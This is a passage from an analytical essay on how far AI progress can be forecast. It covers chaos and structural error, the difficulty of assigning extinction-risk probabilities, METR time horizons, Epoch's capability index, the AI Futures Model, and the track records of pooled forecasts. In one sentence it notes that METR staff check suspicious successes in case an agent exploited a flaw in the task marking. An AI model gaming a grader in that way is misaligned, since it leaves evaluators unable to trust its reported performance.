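
(1/λ) ln(2Δ/δ) = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) + (ln 2)/λ

Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by only (ln 2)/λ, the time errors take to double. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an initial error of 0.1°C takes ten days to reach 3.2°C, which we can suppose is the most the user can tolerate. Measuring today's temperature twice as accurately extends the forecast from ten days to twelve, and extending it to twenty would require measuring 32 times as accurately.

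The formula is only approximate. *Predictability*, a physics paper, points out that λ is an average, so errors grow faster at some times than at others. The formula also describes only very small errors. According to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, errors generally grow more slowly once they are larger, so someone who needs only a rough answer can forecast further ahead than the formula implies.

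Much of this may not apply to AI. No accepted estimate of λ exists for AI progress, and rapid growth alone does not make a system chaotic. If an ability doubles at a fixed rate, a forecast that starts 10% too high will still be 10% too high in five years. Chaos would matter more if small accidents, such as which company made a discovery first, could change the whole field's direction.

Structural error, which comes from a model having the wrong form, is a more serious problem for AI forecasts than uncertainty about the starting point. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) explains why it is harder to deal with. When forecasters are unsure of the starting point, they can run the model many times from slightly different ones and see how far the results spread. If the model has the wrong form, every run contains the same mistake, so the spread may be much too narrow, and better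 measurements won't widen it. Someone who predicts exponential growth when the real path is an S-curve will go wrong even with perfect knowledge of today's level.

Thompson and Smith say that using several models does not solve the problem. A starting point consists of a limited number of quantities, and forecasters can vary each one within a plausible range. But a model could take an unlimited number of forms, so there is no reason to think that the few people happen to have built are a fair sample. If eight of ten models predict that AI will automate research by 2032, the chance is not necessarily 80%.

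Thompson and Smith call the damage done by small structural errors the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with chaos theory's butterfly effect. Their claim that a slightly wrong model will produce wildly wrong probabilities is too strong in general. The mathematics they cite, from Stephen Smale's work in the 1960s, concerns whether two systems behave the same way in the long run. A model can differ from reality in the long run and still stay close to it for as long as anyone needs, so researchers have to find out case by case how quickly a given model diverges.

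Climate scientists have tried to allow for structural error. Thompson and Smith describe how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the models' 90% interval for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the middle of the interval, the interval would have to be about 1.7 times as wide to have a 90% chance of containing the real temperature. The IPCC's adjustment shows that experts can put a figure on structural error, but the figure is a judgement that nobody can check until 2100.

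Thompson and Smith approve of this approach where repeated testing is impossible. Otherwise, they recommend making many predictions and recording when the model fails. AI forecasters need both methods because they can check predictions of benchmark scores every few months but can test a forecast of takeoff at most once.

Another reply to the argument from chaos is that people can often predict a total when they can't predict its parts. Symons and Boschetti use the example of roulette. Nobody can predict a single spin, but on a European wheel a casino keeps an average of 1/37 of each bet. After a million one-dollar bets on red, its profit will almost certainly be between $24,000 and $30,000. Casinos can predict their takings so well that an unusual result alerts them to possible cheating.

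This works because the spins are independent, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. They cancel much less when the parts share causes. If every pair of influences on AI progress has a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million of them still varies about a third as much as a single one. The leading AI companies share chip suppliers and investors, and they learn from each other's methods. An average across companies will probably smooth out one failed training run but not a financial crash or a war over Taiwan.

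### Probabilities without a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster who gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction could justify that number to someone who doubts it.

One way to forecast an event is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough to set prices. Political events are harder to forecast because no two are much alike, though a forecaster can still treat a country leaving the euro as one of many failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for this method to work.

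A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, for example, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

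Track records can't show who is right about extinction risk, because extinction can't be repeated and may be very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, but under a common scoring rule, judges would need to score about 100 million forecasts to be confident of detecting that the first was better.

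This last problem is much less serious for timelines, which mostly involve probabilities nearer the middle of the range. If a forecaster gives 80% to events that happen only 60% of the time, fifty independent forecasts would expose the mistake about nine times in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill at others. Their main worry here is that the milestones are either vague or too narrow to matter. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% and thought it meant little for policy.

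The rest of their argument applies more strongly the further a forecast gets from anything people have measured. The time horizons of earlier models provide a rough reference class for forecasting next year's, but a forecast of when AI will match people at everything has a much weaker one. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some forecasters fill the gap by assuming that such an AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. There are no earlier cases of takeoff, and forecasters disagree about the theory.

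The usual reply is that nobody can avoid using probabilities, since every plan depends on some view of what is likely. Symons and Boschetti make this point about planning in general. Suppose training inspectors now would cost $100 million and would save $2 billion if AI reached a certain level before 2030. A government that cares only about these sums and decides not to train inspectors is acting as though the chance of AI reaching that level in time is below 5%, even if no official ever wrote down a forecast.

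In a comment beneath the essay, a reader applies this point to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They can answer part of the objection, because they think a government that wants to limit people's freedom must give reasons the public can examine, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. That is a reasonable view about who should justify a policy, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

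Still, the reply shows only that people must act on some probability, not that the probability they use is reliable. In the inspectors' case, the government needs only good reason to think the chance is above or below 5%, not a precise figure. Forecasters may be able to provide that even if they disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 60%.

### Can anyone know the limit of prediction?

All four arguments might suggest that AI timelines have some natural limit of precision that forecasters have already reached. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, explain why nobody could know this. They divide the error in a prediction into four parts:

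error = error from poor inputs + error from poorly measured outcomes + error from an imperfect model + ε

More knowledge could remove the first three (epistemic error) but not ε, which is random (aleatoric error). To measure ε, researchers would have to eliminate the other three and see what was left. But they can never be sure they have eliminated them, because someone may always find a better measurement or a better model.

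Predictions of how people's lives will turn out are a good example. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a research challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of data to predict outcomes for families with unmarried parents. The teams did only slightly better than chance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes this as a sign that much of any individual life is unpredictable in practice. Yan and Rahal would say only that the outcomes were unpredictable from the data those teams had. They point out that researchers using other sources, such as administrative records and essays people wrote as children, are beginning to predict some outcomes much more accurately.

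The size of ε also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that asking whether someone will have a child is different from asking when. Similarly, whether AI will do most programming by 2045 is probably less random than the year in which it will first do so.

If Yan and Rahal are right, neither past failures nor past successes can prove how accurate forecasts of AI timelines could ever be. But forecasters can measure their own errors without knowing that limit. A weather service that makes thousands of forecasts under broadly similar conditions can learn that its rain forecasts are wrong one day in ten, even if it doesn't know whether a better service could get that down to one in twenty. AI forecasters can do something similar for benchmark scores, at least while the conditions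 behind those scores stay much the same, but not for an event that will happen only once.

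## Why trend modellers say AI progress can be dated

Trend modellers accept that AI development is an open system, but they argue that such a system can still show regularities that last for years, and that a forecaster who measures one carefully can use it to forecast a date with a range of error. Moore's law is the usual precedent. From the 1970s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for roughly four decades, through several recessions and many changes in industry leadership. Companies planned around the trend even though nobody could have listed the necessary inventions in advance.

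The two main AI trends are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Unlike a transistor count, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. How far to trust the trend therefore depends on how researchers make the estimate.

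### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. AI agents seemed to fail more often because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for a single step, so the team reasoned that a task's length might be a good guide to its difficulty. On a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

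METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

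An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious successes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the marking. They then fit a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length in minutes, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, and the same agent's 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

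A 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and draw a straight line through them. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time. If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, it will reach a longer length H after

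d × log₂(H/h) months.

The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not challenge the exponential growth.

METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, but an exponential fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better. METR does not use an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't rule one out.

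### What the measurements show

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
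|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR puts it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks and a partly different set of models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks made the line steeper by raising GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cutting that of one GPT-4 version by 57%.

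Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This hardly changes the forecast dates. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays any given horizon by less than six weeks. Even if every estimated horizon were double its true value, the delay would be only four months. Trend modellers can therefore tolerate quite large errors in the level of a fast exponential if they have its rate about right.

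Some errors do affect the rate. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If all the times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are double the true times and the times for short tasks are right, the horizon would have doubled about seven times in two years instead of eight, and the doubling time would be 101 days instead of 89.

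Another problem is that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems. Improving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability separately from its time horizon. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so the trend does not seem to depend much on exactly how human time translates into difficulty. They warn that tasks longer than the existing maximum of about 30 hours may not follow the same pattern.

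By early 2026, the leading models could do nearly all the tasks in METR's set. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, stressed how imprecise the measurement was, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. But one bad measurement has a limited effect on a trend, as Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next leading model, which seemed to be well ahead of trend and might have been a fluke.

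METR published a new set of results in November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

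These figures allow a rough check of the method. A forecaster in February 2026 could have started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and applied the doubling time since 2023, which has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Reaching a 40-hour week would take 1.74 doublings. The forecast would therefore have been late September, with a range from August to November, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

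That is a good result for trend modellers, but also a lucky one. Had the forecaster started from the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, at five hours, they would have predicted March 2027. At the top of the interval, AI had already passed the mark. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime.

### How Epoch combines many benchmarks

A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. Epoch's index deals with this by linking many benchmarks, so that harder ones can take over from those that models have mastered. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a simple version, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D of

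1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and an older model scores 90% on the first and 10% on the second. By the formula, the model's capability is 2.2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 units below the second's. A newer model that scores 50% on the second must be 2.2 units more capable than the older one. The formula predicts that it would score about 99% on the first, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on that benchmark, but the second can be used to continue the scale.

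The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the units have no meaning outside the index. Someone can picture a two-hour task but not a gain of ten points. Naam's rule of thumb, based on models with both measures, is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the index should rise by about 15 points a year. By Epoch's count, it has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

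The index has not always risen at this rate. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

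A trend can therefore last for years and then change when researchers find a better method. Someone who started from GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon in March 2023 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected a model to match GPT-5's horizon in about August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out. A one-year error over two and a half years is large for an investor but may be small for a government that had expected such abilities in the 2040s.

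### How the AI Futures Model turns a trend into a date

A trend in time horizons predicts only when AI will reach a given time horizon. To forecast an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project also has to connect time horizons to that milestone. Its model does this with effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, effective compute rises twelvefold.

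The model projects how fast the leading company's effective compute will grow, allowing for help from AI itself. The forecasters separately estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The forecast date is when projected compute reaches that level. Since every input is uncertain, the result is a distribution over dates.

To set the required level, the original model estimated how time horizons grow with effective compute and extended that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would supposedly need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought this was an 80% horizon of one year. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is about nine doublings away. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, simple extrapolation puts it in roughly early 2029. His median was some months earlier,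 in mid-2028, and his model allows the growth to speed up.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon an Automated Coder needs, and they said that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon should grow as effective compute increases, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They therefore added two other ways to set the required level.

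The one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. A simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is then

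5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The definition of the milestone has little effect on the date this method gives. The full model's median requirement is an uplift of 32 instead of 20, and using 32 would add less than four months. The estimate of present uplift has a much larger effect, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the average was 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to about September 2027.

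The doubling time also depends on those surveys. Anthropic staff reported that uplift had grown from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers' impressions. They admit that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argue that a constant bias would not explain such rapid growth. This is reasonable as long as enthusiasm for AI did not grow along with its abilities. By October, Anthropic staff were estimating speed-ups of up to 12 times in informal polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do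 not make a whole company equally fast.

The third method uses AI companies' revenue. Customers will presumably pay more for AI that does more useful work, and revenue is easier to check than staff impressions. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range. That trend can't continue for long, because three more years of it would bring revenue to $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's current output.

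All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign". The methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so their agreement is some evidence for that level. It is weaker evidence for the date, because all three use the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early.

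Each author then weighted the methods and took other evidence into account:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model. They agree quite closely on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, but their medians differ by more than two years and their late dates by 40 years. Their dates, which they have since revised, assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

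### Why the trends might continue

A past trend is a better guide to the future if there is a reason behind it. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws do help forecast AI progress.

Scaling laws describe how AI improves as companies train it with more resources. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell smoothly as they increased computing power, data and the size of the model. Some of these relationships held across more than a ten-million-fold increase. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced loss by about 11%.

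Few regularities in any open system hold over as wide a range as the scaling law for language models, which gives companies a reason to expect a return from a larger model before they build it. But the law relates computing power to loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting words, and doesn't imply any particular time horizon. It also contains no dates, so a forecaster has to know how fast computing power will grow. Halving the loss at this rate would take about a million times as much computing power.

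Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% spends fifty times as much on reinforcement learning without a larger budget, but it can do this only once. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown so far, though the period the prediction covers has another year left.

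Investment is easier to date, because companies commit much of it in advance. A company that wants a large data centre in 2028 must find a site, arrange electricity and order chips well before then. Forecasters can therefore see some of the next two years' computing power already under construction. Sarma and colleagues add that investors are well informed and lose money if they are wrong. But investors can all be wrong together, as they were about internet companies in 2000, and they can cancel announced projects. To forecast computing power beyond the data centres that companies are now building, forecasters must again extrapolate.

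Forecasters also disagree about how much this input explains. Infobae reports that METR concluded Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from AI's help with research and was not caused by faster growth in computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Budgets are a fairly good guide to future progress if the economists are right, but if METR is right, progress could surprise even forecasters who knew every budget in advance.

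Trend modellers also argue that different measures show similar trends. METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, although the length of the time horizons varied by field. OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

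METR's logistic formula allows a rough comparison. Its left-hand side rose by 1.05 on the shorter tasks. Doubling a task's length lowered it by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Seven months of progress was therefore equivalent to between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings of task length, or one doubling every three to five months. This is close to METR's rate and comes from real work, although OpenAI was assessing its own models. Naam uses the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time and finds much slower growth.

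Agreement between the measures is less convincing because Epoch's index and most of METR's tasks favour work that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning is most effective on that kind of work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters have only one set of results for such tasks, so they do not yet have a trend to extend.

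METR's view of the near future is fairly favourable to the trend modellers for work that a program can mark. After examining Anthropic's internal data, it saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

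## Why some forecasters trust pooled judgement, and how forecasts have scored

Trend modellers must choose which trend to extend and how long to assume it will last, and nobody can validate those choices in advance. Some forecasters therefore prefer to pool probabilities from many people and judge those people by their track records. The participants don't have to agree on a model. One can extrapolate time horizons while another worries about electricity supplies, and the pooled forecast reflects both.

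The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to establish this approach. In a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, his team identified a small group of volunteers who kept beating the rest on geopolitical questions, and he called them superforecasters. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, he wants the institute's surveys to replace overconfident proclamations in the AI debate with precise predictions that policymakers can use.

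### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Counting the event as 1, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Their average forecast is 50%, and its squared error is only 0.25. The improvement of 0.06 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, and the same relationship holds for any group:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

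The average forecast therefore never does worse than the group's members do on average, and it does much better when they disagree a lot. It may still do worse than the best member, who in this case said 80%. If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging does not remove it.

Forecasters often use the median of a group's forecasts, which a few extreme answers can't distort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts in the institute's 2022 tournament. If accuracy were normally distributed, a gain of that size would lift an average participant above about 84% of the others.

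### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. If someone gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to n events, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration is how closely someone's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An example with ten events can show how it differs from the Brier score. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five does.

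| Forecaster | First five events | Last five events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% each | 50% each | 0.25 |
| Cara | 100% each | 0% each | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened. But Ben's forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for, and this worsens his Brier score. Cara can tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as Ana can, but she is overconfident, which worsens her score too.

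Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. They estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own assessment of the risk from its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With only three questions, that could easily be bad luck.

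### Who does the forecasting

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says Katja Grace has led the organization's survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers know the technology well, but most have no practice at forecasting, and nobody scores each researcher's forecasts.

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A journalist who interviews one expert will therefore miss much of the uncertainty, even if that expert gives a wide range.

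Anyone can join Metaculus, which scores each forecast when the answer is known. Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that the site gives more weight to people who have been right before. The essay cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus did much better than a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened so far. Metaculus's advantage was 0.88 points on the 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 on all questions. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

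Different pools can produce very different dates. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which uses Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, listed a 49% chance of AGI before 2030 and 83% before 2045, as updated in June 2026. In LEAP's spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave even odds of it arriving by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both groups gave only an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s.

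Definitions account for some of this gap of more than 25 years. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in who answered. The market odds are not very precise either. AI Digest listed a 30% chance that AGI would perform any computer-based task within an hour by the end of 2026, but only a 27% chance of AGI before 2028, a year later. People may have had different definitions in mind, but a difference of a few points between such figures means little.

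LEAP's questions can also mislead, because the panel itself decides the answers to some of them. The AGI question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Another asked which of several scenarios panellists would say most closely resembled the state of AI in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. The Institute first published this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that a probability could not be derived from what respondents had been asked. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute corrected its report.

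### Test scores mostly rose faster than people expected

The Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Participants did poorly on the AI questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

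Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. The pooled medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. This supports trend modelling, at least over two or three years.

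LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

The forecast was clearly too low, but the score makes AI's improvement look more sudden than it was. As a reader pointed out beneath the Institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2's average score across many sets of similar difficulty could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 58%.

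In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The people who answered AI Digest's survey did better on benchmarks. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more bullish than most researchers. Epoch compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

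| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
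| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to LEAP's panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

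Todd made the same mistake as the experts. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If those were 80% ranges, he should have expected one miss in five, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about a quarter of the time. The number of misses could therefore be chance, but their size is harder to explain that way.

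The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The researchers Grace's team surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

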